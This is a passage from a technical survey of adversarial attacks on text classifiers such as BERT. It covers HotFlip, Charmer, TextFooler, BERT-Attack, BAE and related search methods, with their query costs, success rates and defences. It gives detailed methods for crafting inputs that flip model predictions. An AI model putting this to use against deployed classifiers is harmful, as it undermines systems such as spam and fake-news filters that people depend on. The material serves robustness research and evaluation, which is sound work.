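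That ratio overstates the advantage of gradients, because a query-based attack can find promising positions first and try every character only at those positions. HotFlip also has to start its search from scratch for each text. *White-to-Black* (2019) lists this as one of HotFlip's main drawbacks and trains a separate network to imitate HotFlip's choices.

### Results on news articles

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a tenth of the AG News test set using beam search with a width of 10, and allowed HotFlip to change up to 10% of the characters in each article. They rejected any edit that produced another word in the classifier's vocabulary, since a real word is more likely to change the meaning. They varied how confident the classifier had to be in the wrong label for an attack to count as a success. Even when they required 90% confidence, HotFlip succeeded on more than 90% of articles. Greedy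 search did worse, especially when the required confidence was high.

At a required confidence of 50%, HotFlip changed an average of 4.18% of characters, or about eight in a 200-character text. Around 80% of its edits were swaps, and deletions were about twice as common as insertions. People labelled the altered articles almost as accurately as the originals.

The query-based baseline in this experiment was much weaker. It could replace a character with any other in the alphabet, but it tried changes at random instead of first looking for the positions that mattered most. HotFlip's clear win therefore shows that using a gradient is better than guessing, but does not show whether it is better than a well-organised series of queries.

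### Training on the altered texts

HotFlip is fast enough to generate new adversarial examples throughout training. To save more time, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed one gradient per training text and made all the highest-scoring swaps at once, changing 20% of the characters. They compared this with adversarial training that used random character changes or added noise to the character embeddings in a direction that increases the loss. They then attacked each classifier with the full beam search, using only swaps.

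| Training | Error on unaltered articles | HotFlip success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise on the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real altered text worked better than training on altered embeddings, and it slightly improved accuracy on ordinary articles. Still, HotFlip succeeded more than two-thirds of the time against the best-defended classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the use of a quick attack in training and a stronger beam search in the test.

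### Why the method failed on words

The same formula can rank word swaps if each one-hot vector represents a word. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies film-review sentences from SST. Replacing a word is more likely to change a sentence's meaning than misspelling one, so they required each substitute to have the same part of speech as the original and an embedding with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also did not allow HotFlip to replace very common words or to swap a word for another form of itself.

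Under these rules, HotFlip found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one of them, a negative review called "enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film. Changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier label the review positive.

The constraints probably explain much of this failure. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), HotFlip kept swapping tokens until the prediction changed, and a single swap was enough for 31.7% of sentiment examples. The figures come from different models, but the gap is large. Li and colleagues also struggled to find substitutes that met a similarity constraint. On AG News, their search became so slow that they dropped the constraint.

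Tight constraints also make the gradient less useful. HotFlip saves work on character swaps because a 200-character text has about 14,000 possible swaps, most of which leave it readable. If each word has only a few permitted substitutes, an attacker can test them all with forward passes and get the exact loss for each.

The estimate also becomes less accurate over longer distances. In the toy example, the gradient at "perfect" was (−3, 1), which gave "spotless" an estimated gain of 1.6. Add a candidate, "flawless", at (0.73, 0.29), with an estimated gain of 0.9. Suppose the loss bends downwards equally in every direction, so that the true gain is lower than the estimate by twice the squared distance. "Spotless" is 0.76 away from "perfect", so its true gain is 1.6 − 1.16 = 0.44. "Flawless" is only 0.28 away, so its true gain is 0.9 − 0.16 = 0.74, which means the gradient ranks the two words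 in the wrong order.

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, measured how often such mistakes happen in attacks on a dense retriever, a network that finds documents relevant to a search query. The token swap ranked first by gradient was the best one 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. This is far better than choosing at random from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but an attack that uses only the top-ranked swap will usually miss the best one. The figures may differ for classifiers.

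The usual remedy is to use the gradient to shortlist candidates and then test each one exactly. In experiments by Su and colleagues, each edit took 150 such tests. The version of HotFlip commonly used to attack retrievers takes all 150 candidates from one randomly chosen position. Su and colleagues instead took the top five at each of 30 positions, which raised the success rate against one retriever by about 15 percentage points, to 81%.

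Character swaps can also move a word far in the classifier's internal representation. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "past" to "pas!t", the closest words in that representation became "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor". HotFlip can tolerate errors in its estimates because it has many other swaps to choose from and needs only a few that work.

HotFlip also depends on gradients that reflect how the model behaves. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* describes a sentiment model altered to have misleading gradients. On that model, HotFlip typically wasted its first swap on the first token, and the share of examples that needed two swaps was about the same as the share that had needed one before the alteration.

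### Gradient attacks on models that read subwords

HotFlip needs a derivative for each character, but BERT and most other transformers take subwords as input, which are whole words or pieces of words. Changing one letter can change how a word is split. BERT's tokenizer keeps "boston" as one token but splits "bosfon" into "bo", "sf" and "on". The gradient at "boston" does not directly estimate the effect of that change, because the change replaces one embedding with three.

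Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) got round this with an attack called CWBA, described in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*. It uses the size of the gradient at each word to choose which words to attack, then splits each chosen word into at least three subwords. It keeps the first and last subwords and searches for replacements for those in the middle. Like GBDA, it uses gradient steps to adjust the probability of each possible subword. The objective rewards misclassification and penalises subwords that differ from the originals in length or appearance. CWBA compares appearance using an image network's representations of the printed subwords.

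On AG News, CWBA cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%. DeepWordBug, a query-based attack from 2018 that puts random typos in important words, cut it to 23.7%. When CWBA attacked random words instead of those with the largest gradients, accuracy fell only to 54.2%.

CWBA's search can produce a word that BERT's tokenizer splits differently from the split used in the search. This happened to 31.2% of altered words but caused only 3% of attacks to fail. Human judges identified 93.4% of the altered words in news articles and could correct 82.4% of them.

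Liu and colleagues report an average of 6.1 queries for CWBA and 319 for DeepWordBug, but the two counts aren't comparable, because CWBA's count cannot include the 300 gradient steps it runs before it tests a text. A single run takes about as much computation as 900 forward passes. If the run fails, CWBA attacks more words and starts another run, up to a limit of 15 words.

### Charmer: testing positions first

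*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) returns to query-based attacks with Charmer, which works on any classifier that outputs scores, whether it reads characters, subwords or words. Charmer chooses each edit in two stages. It first tries a space in place of each character and in each gap between characters, and records the loss each time. It then takes the 20 positions with the highest loss, tries every character and deletion at each, and keeps the edit with the highest loss. It repeats this until the label flips or it reaches a limit of 10 edits, or 20 on AG News.

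A text of L characters has 2L + 1 positions, including the gaps, so each edit takes

(2L + 1) + 20(|V| + 1)

queries. SST-2 sentences have about 214 positions on average and an alphabet of 55 characters, which gives 214 + 1,120 = 1,334 queries per edit. Trying every character at every position would take about 12,000. Charmer needed an average of 1.47 edits on SST-2, or roughly 2,000 queries per sentence. A faster version, Charmer-Fast, tries every character at only one position and takes about 270 queries per edit.

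For the 200-character text with 70 possible characters, five Charmer edits would take about 9,100 queries, far fewer than 700,000 but still about 60 times the computation of HotFlip with a beam of 10. The gradient can therefore save a lot of computation on a classifier that reads characters. This shortcut isn't available on BERT, where the comparison is different. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran several attacks on BERT with AG News, all on the same kind of graphics processor.

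| Attack | Access | Success rate | Characters changed | Encoder similarity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | scores | 60.5% | 11.8 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| CWBA | gradients | 86.7% | 15.7 | 0.65 | 174.2 |
| Charmer, gradient version | gradients | 86.9% | 7.3 | 0.87 | 8.2 |
| Charmer-Fast | scores | 95.9% | 4.9 | 0.92 | 3.1 |
| Charmer | scores | 98.5% | 3.7 | 0.95 | 8.7 |

The gradient version of Charmer is the closest comparison because it allows the same edits. It blends the embeddings of all the candidate texts, adjusts the weights in the blend with gradient steps, and selects the text with the largest weight, rather than testing each candidate. The blend doesn't correspond to any real text, so the selected text may not be the most effective attack.

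Charmer had a higher success rate than its gradient version on all five datasets in the study. The gradient version was faster, though only slightly on AG News. Charmer-Fast succeeded more often, changed fewer characters and took less time than the gradient version on every dataset. A graphics processor can run many short texts at once, so exact tests take a developer little time.

This is strong evidence against one way of using gradients, but other designs might do better. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest combining the speed of their gradient-based version with the success rate of their query-based one.

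### Using the victim's explanations

Some classification systems output an explanation with each prediction, ranking the words by how much they influenced it. Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking interpretable NLP systems*, use this ranking in an attack called AdvChar. It goes through the words in ranked order, changing one character in each until the label flips. It stops early if the ranking changes too much, because the attack is also meant to keep the explanation looking normal.

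The number of queries depends heavily on the explanation method. Against BERT on AG News, AdvChar averaged 34 queries and succeeded 76% of the time with LIME, which fits a simple model to the victim's behaviour around one text. With saliency maps, which are based on the victim's gradients, it averaged 256 queries and succeeded 75% of the time. TextBugger, an older query-based attack, used 103 queries and succeeded 73% of the time.

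The count of 34 almost certainly leaves out most runs of the victim model, because LIME normally runs the model on hundreds or thousands of altered copies of a text to produce one explanation. The low count may still be realistic for an outside attacker, because the service does those runs and the attacker sees only the result.

### Can spelling correction stop these attacks?

Character attacks leave misspellings, so an obvious defence is to repair the text before classifying it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested Charmer against two such defences on SST-2. One is a spelling corrector, and the other gives similarly spelled words the same code, so that many typos make no difference to the classifier.

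Earlier tests of these defences barred the attacker from changing the same word twice, altering the first or last letter of a word, changing words shorter than four letters, or using anything except lower-case English letters. Under these rules, Charmer succeeded on 70.3% of sentences against the corrector and 0.96% against the shared codes. Without them, it succeeded on 100% against both. Lifting only the last restriction raised its success rate against the shared codes to 98.1%. Spaces inside words caused particular trouble. For example, the corrector turned "ch rming" into "cold running".

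Adversarial training held up better. Training BERT on Charmer's examples reduced the success rate of single-character attacks from 64.0% to 20.3%. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 92.4% to 87.2%, whereas HotFlip's training had slightly improved accuracy on news articles. The training did not protect against word substitution, as TextFooler succeeded about 95% of the time before and after it.

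## TextFooler: choosing word swaps from the model's confidence scores

TextFooler replaces whole words with other correctly spelled words, so a spelling corrector has no errors to fix. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented it as a simple baseline for an attacker who can read the target model's confidence scores but not its weights.

### The algorithm

To measure how much a word matters to the victim, TextFooler deletes it, submits the shortened text and records how far the score of the correct label falls. If F_Y(X) is the score of the correct label Y for the text X, and X∖w is the text without the word w, the importance of w is

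I_w = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

If deleting a word w changes the predicted label to another class Z, TextFooler also adds the rise in Z's score, F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X), to the word's importance. With two classes, one score rises by as much as the other falls, so the importance is twice the fall in the original label's score. For example, if deleting a word takes a review from 96% negative to 40% negative, its importance is 0.56 + 0.56 = 1.12.

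TextFooler sorts the words by importance and drops very common ones such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. It then takes the remaining words in order and does the following for each:

1. It looks up the 50 nearest words in an embedding table and keeps those whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7.
2. It discards candidates with a different part of speech.
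3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those that bring the sentence-encoder similarity below a threshold.
4. It submits the surviving texts to the victim. If any of them flips the label, it outputs the one most similar to the original text and stops. If none does, it keeps the swap that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

Ordinary embeddings place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, and these can include opposites such as "good" and "bad". Jin and colleagues therefore used embeddings that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms. These still produce poor candidates, and the sentence encoder removes some of them. In the review "like a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the encoder and with "mise" when it didn't.

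Removing the sentence encoder from TextFooler makes the attack more effective and reduces the number of queries, but the altered texts are less similar to the originals. On the short film reviews of MR, BERT's after-attack accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, the average number of queries from 166 to 131, and average similarity from 0.65 to 0.58. The attack tests more candidates on the victim model for each word, but it uses fewer queries overall because it needs to change fewer words.

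### One review, query by query

In an example from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler made an LSTM classify this negative review as positive: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack replaced "contrived" with "engineered", "situations" with "circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The table shows how the queries might have added up. The three swaps come from the paper, but their order, the scores and the numbers of candidates are illustrative.

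| Step | Queries | Score for "negative" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the original review | 1 | 96% |
| Delete each of the 12 words in turn | 12 | 96% |
| Try substitutes for "contrived" | 14 | 81% |
| Try substitutes for "situations" | 20 | 62% |
| Try substitutes for "totally" | 11 | 41% |

For "contrived", TextFooler takes 50 neighbours from the embedding table. Suppose 30 of them pass the 0.7 limit, 19 of those are adjectives, and 14 keep the sentence similar enough. The attacker queries the model only for those 14, but has to run the sentence encoder on all 19. None of the 14 flips the label, so TextFooler substitutes "engineered", which lowers the score most. For "totally", perhaps three of the 11 candidates flip the label, and TextFooler picks "fully" because it leaves the sentence closest to the original.

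TextFooler uses 58 queries in total, including 13 to score the original review and rank its words. Four of those 13 are wasted because TextFooler scores "the", "in", "are" and "from" before dropping them.

### Results on BERT, and how queries grow with length

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. One dataset, Fake News, contains long articles that a classifier must label as real or fake.

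| Dataset | Words per text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries | Queries per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 | 8.3 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 | 8.3 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 | 5.4 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 5.3 |
| Fake News | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 | 5.0 |

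BERT held up best on fake news, but only against attempts to make it call a fake article real. Jin and colleagues found this much harder than making it call a real article fake, which was easy.

From MR to Fake News, the texts get 44 times longer and the number of queries increases 27-fold, so growth is slightly slower than linear. Running time probably grows faster than the query count, since each query also runs the victim model on a longer text. For search methods that retry every position after each change, the number of queries grows with the square of the text length. When Yoo and colleagues compared this kind of greedy search with ranking by deletion, using the same substitutes and constraints, greedy search took 35 queries on MR and 810 on Yelp, while ranking by deletion took 29 and 189.

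Ranking the words in a 215-word IMDB review takes about 216 queries, including one for the original text. The other 918 or so, 81% of the IMDB total, are for trying replacements. The attack changed about 13 words per review and can try at most 50 substitutes for each word, so changed words account for no more than about 650 of the 918. The rest presumably went to words it tried to replace but left unchanged, and to reviews where it tried every word and failed.

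The number of replacement queries also depends on the victim model. On the same IMDB data, TextFooler needed 524 queries against a convolutional network, 666 against an LSTM and 1,134 against BERT. Ranking takes the same number of queries for all three, so BERT took about three times as many replacement queries as the convolutional network. BERT was also the only one whose accuracy stayed above 0.3%. Counts also vary between experiments: the *LBA* study's averages for TextFooler on MR and IMDB are about a third lower.

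Jin and colleagues note that an attacker with the model's weights could find the important words from gradients. On IMDB, one backward pass would then replace about 215 queries, but the other 918 would remain. To save more than a fifth of the queries, the attacker would also have to use gradients to help choose the substitutes.

Even the lower query counts are a problem for an outside attacker. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, say that generating one adversarial example usually takes hundreds or thousands of queries. Their method reduces the average number of queries by a factor of 3 to 30.

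### How much the ranking contributes

To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random order and kept everything else the same, including the share of words changed. BERT's after-attack accuracy rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on MR and from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News. The choice of words matters a great deal if an attack may change only three or four words of a 20-word review.

An attack without ranking might still succeed. The random version had to stop after changing the same share of words, but an attacker could keep going. In the Yelp experiment by Yoo and colleagues, where the search could change every word if necessary, random order succeeded on 29.9% of reviews and ranking by deletion on 33.7%.

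Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, ran a similar test with their own attack on MNLI, where BERT started at 85.1% accuracy.

| Order of attack | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important words first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Least important words first | 27.2% | 15.0% |

Swapping words in the worst possible order still flipped most of the labels. A good ranking raises the success rate, but much of its benefit is that the attack changes less of the text.

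### Substitutes from a masked language model

TextFooler's embedding table gives a word the same neighbours in every sentence. Jin and colleagues found that this produced wrong senses and broken grammar. For example, "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money", and "is biking" became "is motorcycle". Two attacks from 2020, BERT-Attack and BAE, replace the table with a masked language model, which predicts words from the surrounding text. Both use BERT without fine-tuning it for the victim's task, so they still need only the victim's scores.

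BERT-Attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, except that it replaces each word with BERT's mask token instead of deleting it. To find substitutes, it runs the whole text through its own copy of BERT and takes the most probable words at every position. Because no word is masked in this pass, one pass covers every position and the predictions stay closer in meaning to the original words. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT might just as well predict "dog".

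When BERT splits a word into pieces, BERT-Attack combines the candidates for each piece and ranks the combinations by perplexity. With 48 candidates per piece, the setting in the TextAttack library, a two-piece word has 2,304 combinations. Ranking them adds computation but no queries.

Li and colleagues compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler's published results on BERT. Each cell gives TextFooler's figure first.

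| Dataset | Queries | Words changed | Accuracy after | Encoder similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 357 / 213 | 22.0% / 15.4% | 12.5% / 10.6% | 0.57 / 0.63 |
| IMDB | 1,134 / 454 | 6.1% / 4.4% | 13.6% / 11.4% | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| Fake News | 4,403 / 1,558 | 11.7% / 1.1% | 19.3% / 15.5% | 0.76 / 0.81 |

BERT-Attack uses fewer queries than TextFooler to find replacements, but ranking the words in an IMDB review still takes about 216 queries, nearly half its total. On Fake News, ranking takes more than half. Using a gradient only to rank the words could therefore save a much larger share of BERT-Attack's queries than of TextFooler's. BERT-Attack is also faster, taking 16.0 seconds per IMDB review compared with 42.4 for TextFooler, partly because it doesn't run a sentence encoder on every candidate.

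Some of the improvement probably comes from looser constraints. BERT-Attack does not check parts of speech, and in TextAttack it requires a sentence similarity of only 0.2, compared with about 0.94 for BAE. A masked language model can also easily produce antonyms, because "bad" often fits where "good" does. BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms when it attacks a sentiment classifier, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated words.

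*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word it is attacking and takes BERT's 50 best predictions for the gap. It then filters them with a part-of-speech check and a minimum sentence similarity of 0.8. BAE runs BERT again for each word it attacks, which adds computation but lets the predictions take earlier swaps into account. It can also insert a word next to an existing one, as when it turned "delights" into "pleasant delights".

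When BAE only replaced words, it was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of seven datasets. On MR, BERT's accuracy was 44.1% under BAE and 30.7% under TextFooler. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that the helper's replacements barely disturb the victim because both started as the same network. That can't be the whole explanation, because BERT-Attack uses the same helper and beat TextFooler's published results. BAE's stricter filters probably matter as well. When BAE could both replace a word and insert one at each position, accuracy on MR fell to 19.2%.

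BAE's replacements are more fluent than TextFooler's. Given "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE's replacements produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". Human judges also found BAE's texts more natural.

*A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) provides a fairer test of fluency because its attack succeeds about as often as TextFooler. The attack gives BERT the original sentence and a copy with one word hidden, then discards predictions that are too far from the original word in TextFooler's embedding table. On MR, it reduced the BERT classifier's accuracy to 10.7%, while TextFooler reduced it to 11.5%. It added grammatical errors at a rate of 0.7%, compared with 1.26% for TextFooler. On SNLI, which contains sentence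 pairs, the rates were 1.9% and 9.7%. Maheshwary and colleagues note that running BERT for every word makes their attack slow.

### How this family became the usual test

TextFooler and similar attacks work on any classifier that returns scores, whatever its architecture. They were also fast for their time. Li and colleagues found that an earlier genetic attack took 2,582 seconds per IMDB review, about 60 times as long as TextFooler. Yoo and colleagues recommend word importance ranking when time is short or the texts are long.

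Software then made these attacks the easy choice. Jin and colleagues released their code, trained victim models and test texts. The TextAttack library packaged TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and others as recipes that a researcher can run with one command. Its version of TextFooler roughly reproduces the original results on BERT, with success rates of 88.7% on MR and 79.5% on AG News, where Jin and colleagues reported 86.7% on both.

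Morris and colleagues used the same library to run several attack recipes against an LSTM that classified 77.3% of SST-2 sentences correctly. TextFooler reduced its accuracy to 2.2% and BAE to 25.5%, but HotFlip, which uses gradients, reduced it only to 64.6%. The HotFlip recipe may change at most two words and requires close substitutes, while TextFooler may change any number of words, so the gap is weak evidence about the value of gradients. A developer looking for failures would still naturally choose TextFooler.

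Researchers now also use TextFooler partly out of habit. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, uses TextFooler and TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word swaps. The paper acknowledges that newer attacks exist but notes that TextAttack contains none from after 2020. It also reports the average number of queries per successful attack and treats a higher number as a sign of a stronger defence.

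Other recent evaluations make similar choices:

- *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) tests BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5 with TextFooler and BERT-Attack.
- *RTD-Guard* (2026), a detector of altered texts, uses TextFooler, a stricter variant of it, BAE and PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet.
- *ZeroGAR* (2026) tests models that classify the nodes of a graph, using the text attached to each node. Most of its text attacks have a language model write the new text, but it adds TextFooler for subtler changes and uses BAE, PWWS and HotFlip as baselines.

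*RTD-Guard* says it focuses on words because spell-checkers easily filter character attacks. That reason is weak, because Charmer, a character attack, succeeded against a spelling corrector.

These attacks also serve as baselines for new ones. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) compares a genetic attack with BAE and with A2T, which ranks words by gradient. In the best case, the genetic attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE reduced it to 27.6%. However, the genetic attack changed nearly twice as many words and had no constraint on part of speech or similarity, so the result doesn't show that genetic search is better than ranking.

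Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, tested TextFooler on decision models, a newer kind of victim model that reads an instruction along with the text and returns a choice with a probability. They counted a successful attack as label-consistent only if two separate language models still gave the altered text its correct label. The table shows results on one decision model, Jev. The query counts are averages over four datasets and include failed attacks.

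| Attack | Queries | Success on SST-2 | Label-consistent | Success on SMS spam | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 115 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 3.1% |
| TextFooler | 329 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 2.1% |
| Charmer | 5,756 | 94.9% | 59.2% | 83.5% | 50.5% |

More than half of TextFooler's successes on SST-2 failed the check. Some of those may be good adversarial examples that the checking models also misclassified, but others probably changed the meaning. Charmer found far more label-consistent failures but used 17 times as many queries. A developer who tested Jev with TextFooler alone would conclude that it was much more robust than it is.

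## Ranking words by gradient or by query in the same search space

An attacker who has BERT's weights could run TextFooler with one change, ranking words by gradient instead of by deleting them one at a time. Comparing published attacks can't isolate the effect of that change, because HotFlip, TextFooler and BERT-Attack also differ in the edits they allow. Yoo and colleagues tested it directly in 2020 by changing only the search method within the same attack.

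### Holding the search space fixed

Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with an older genetic attack, but the two attacks filtered their texts differently, TextFooler with a sentence encoder and the genetic attack with a language model. Yoo and colleagues describe a more uneven comparison from 2019, in which an attack with no constraint on meaning was claimed to beat the same genetic attack, which did constrain meaning.

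They used three search spaces, which took substitute words from an embedding table, HowNet and WordNet respectively. In each, a substitute had to have the same part of speech as the original word, and the whole text had to stay above a similarity threshold of 0.9. The attack could change each word only once and could not change very common words. The victim models were BERT, on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM, on Yelp and MR. Combining these five model-dataset pairs with the three search spaces gave 15 scenarios, each with 1,000 texts, or 500 for MR.

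### The search methods

Every method is designed to raise the same score, 1 − F_y(x'), where F_y(x') is the victim model's probability for the correct label y given the altered text x'.

Five of the methods rank the words first and then try substitutes in that order, keeping the best one for each word until the label flips. They differ only in the ranking:

- Deletion ranking removes each word and measures the change in score, much as TextFooler does.
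- Unknown-token ranking replaces each word with the placeholder that a model uses for words outside its vocabulary.
- PWWS multiplies the unknown-token result by the largest gain from any of the word's substitutes, so it has to test all the substitutes in advance.
- Gradient ranking uses the size of the loss gradient at each word.
- Random order serves as the baseline.

If e_i is the embedding of word i and L is the loss, the gradient score is

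I(x_i) = ‖∇_{e_i} L(x, y)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. When BERT splits a word into pieces, the attack averages their gradients first.

Greedy search and beam search skip the ranking and retry every position before each change.

The genetic algorithm starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one word changed. In each round it keeps the best copy and builds the other 59 by crossover, which combines words from two parents and favours parents with better scores. It then replaces a random word in each new text with the best substitute. Particle swarm optimisation also maintains 60 texts. It scores the substitutes at every position in each text, picks one change at random, and mixes the result with the best earlier version of that text and the best version of any text so far. Because it tests every position, each round needs many more queries than a round of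 the genetic algorithm. Both algorithms stop after 20 rounds.

In the original versions of both attacks, crossover could produce texts that broke the constraints. Yoo and colleagues also checked the texts produced by crossover, so that neither attack had a larger search space than the other methods.

### What the gradient saved

The table shows results for BERT on Yelp. Query counts cover each method's successful attacks, and the shares of words changed cover only texts that every method attacked successfully.

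| Search method | Success, embeddings | Queries | Words changed | Success, HowNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 8.2% | 72.3% | 279 |
| Gradient ranking | 33.2% | 55 | 6.2% | 77.6% | 189 |
| Unknown-token ranking | 33.2% | 187 | 6.5% | 92.3% | 344 |
| Deletion ranking | 33.7% | 189 | 6.9% | 91.9% | 364 |
| PWWS | 35.3% | 259 | 4.4% | 95.1% | 1,300 |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 3.4% | 93.2% | 3,668 |
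| Beam search, 8 texts | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.2% | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.1% | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.6% | 96.6% | 62,346 |

With embedding synonyms, gradient ranking succeeded almost as often as deletion ranking and used 134 fewer queries, a 71% reduction. That saving is close to the number of words in an average Yelp review, as one would expect if the gradient replaced one query per word. The percentage saved is much larger than the roughly one fifth that TextFooler could have saved on IMDB, because the strict similarity threshold left few substitutes to try for each word.

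With HowNet, gradient ranking's success rate was more than 14 percentage points lower than that of either deletion or unknown-token ranking. Its lower average query count is also less impressive there, because the average includes only successful attacks, which were fewer and probably easier.

Yoo and colleagues found that, of the two query-based rankings, unknown-token ranking matched or beat the gradient in 12 of 15 scenarios and deletion ranking did so in 9. Most of the differences were small. In the ten scenarios without HowNet, gradient and unknown-token ranking were never more than 2.2 points apart. The gradient beat both query-based rankings in three scenarios, all on MR, and the largest margin was 3 points, or 15 of the 500 reviews.

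Gradient ranking had its worst result against BERT on SNLI with HowNet, where it succeeded on 68.4% of texts, compared with 82.6% for random order and 85.1% for unknown-token ranking. In most other scenarios, gradient ranking beat random order, though often by only a percentage point or two.

The order in which the attack changes words affects its success even though it can change every eligible word, probably because the similarity constraint compares the altered text with the original. An early swap that has little effect uses up some of the permitted change and may rule out a better swap later.

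The slower methods found more adversarial examples but used far more queries. Particle swarm succeeded only 1.2% more often than beam search on average, while using 6.3 times as many queries even after Yoo and colleagues left out one extreme case. The genetic algorithm beat beam search in one scenario and used more queries in 11. On very short texts, ranking words can waste queries. For SNLI with embedding synonyms, plain greedy search needed 7 queries, compared with 22 for deletion ranking, and succeeded slightly more often.

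### Does the backward pass count as a query?

Yoo and colleagues ran all their attacks in the TextAttack library. According to TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference*, deletion and unknown-token tests go through the same function as ordinary queries, and that function also reports when the query budget has run out. Gradient ranking skips the function and gets the gradient directly from the model. The count of 55 queries on Yelp therefore excludes the forward and backward pass that produced the ranking.

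The omission matters little for computation. If a backward pass takes as much work as two forward passes, the gradient method takes the equivalent of about 58 forward passes, still less than a third of the 189 for deletion. On SNLI with embedding synonyms, including the backward pass raises the gradient method's count from 5 to 8.

The ranking method matters more in comparisons under a query budget. An attack that ranks words by gradient or takes them in random order can start replacing them at once, while one that ranks by deletion must first use one query per word. Yoo and colleagues found that gradient ranking and random order were therefore ahead at the smallest budgets. An outsider can get this advantage in practice with random order, but gradient ranking requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has them rarely faces a query budget.

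### Why a large gradient can point to the wrong word

The gradient's size shows how steeply the loss could rise if the word's embedding moved in the most damaging direction, but a real substitute may lie in a different direction. Suppose a negative review mentions "a tedious plot", with a gradient of (4, 0) at "tedious" and (1, 1) at "plot". The scores are 4 and 2, so the attack starts with "tedious". If the only permitted substitute for "tedious" differs from it by (0, 0.8), the estimated gain is 4 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0. A substitute for "plot" that differs by (0.5, 0.4) has an estimated gain of 0.9, but the attack tries it second.

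Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, recommend multiplying the gradient by the difference between the embeddings, as HotFlip does, because both the direction and the length of the change matter. They add that any gradient score assumes that the loss is nearly linear and that all the other words stay fixed. The second assumption is a particular problem for a ranking computed once at the start, since every swap changes the text from which the remaining scores were computed. Deletion ranking has the same weakness when it is computed once.

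Deletion is also an imperfect test of a word's importance. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, object that removing a word can change the meaning of the sentence, so it's unclear whether the score fell because the word was important or because the sentence no longer made sense. Like the gradient's size, a deletion score also doesn't take into account the available substitutes.

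Ranking words without testing their substitutes seems to lower the success rate when there are many substitutes. For BERT on MR with HowNet substitutes, deletion ranking succeeded on 53.6% of reviews and gradient ranking on 56.6%. PWWS, which tests the substitutes before ranking the words, succeeded on 73.6%. But it needed 205 queries, almost as many as greedy search, which needed 214 and succeeded on 78.6%.

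A gradient could estimate the gain from every substitute without those extra queries, as in HotFlip. Yoo and colleagues did not include such a method, so their experiment tests only the gradient's size as a guide to which words to change. It does not test whether gradients help to choose the substitutes, the step that uses most of TextFooler's queries.

The SNLI result also suggests that the substitutes matter. The attack computes the gradient ranking from the original text before trying any substitutes, so the words came in the same order in all three search spaces. That order did slightly better than random with embedding synonyms and WordNet, and did badly only with HowNet. Perhaps the words with the largest gradients had HowNet substitutes that used up the permitted change without moving the score much.

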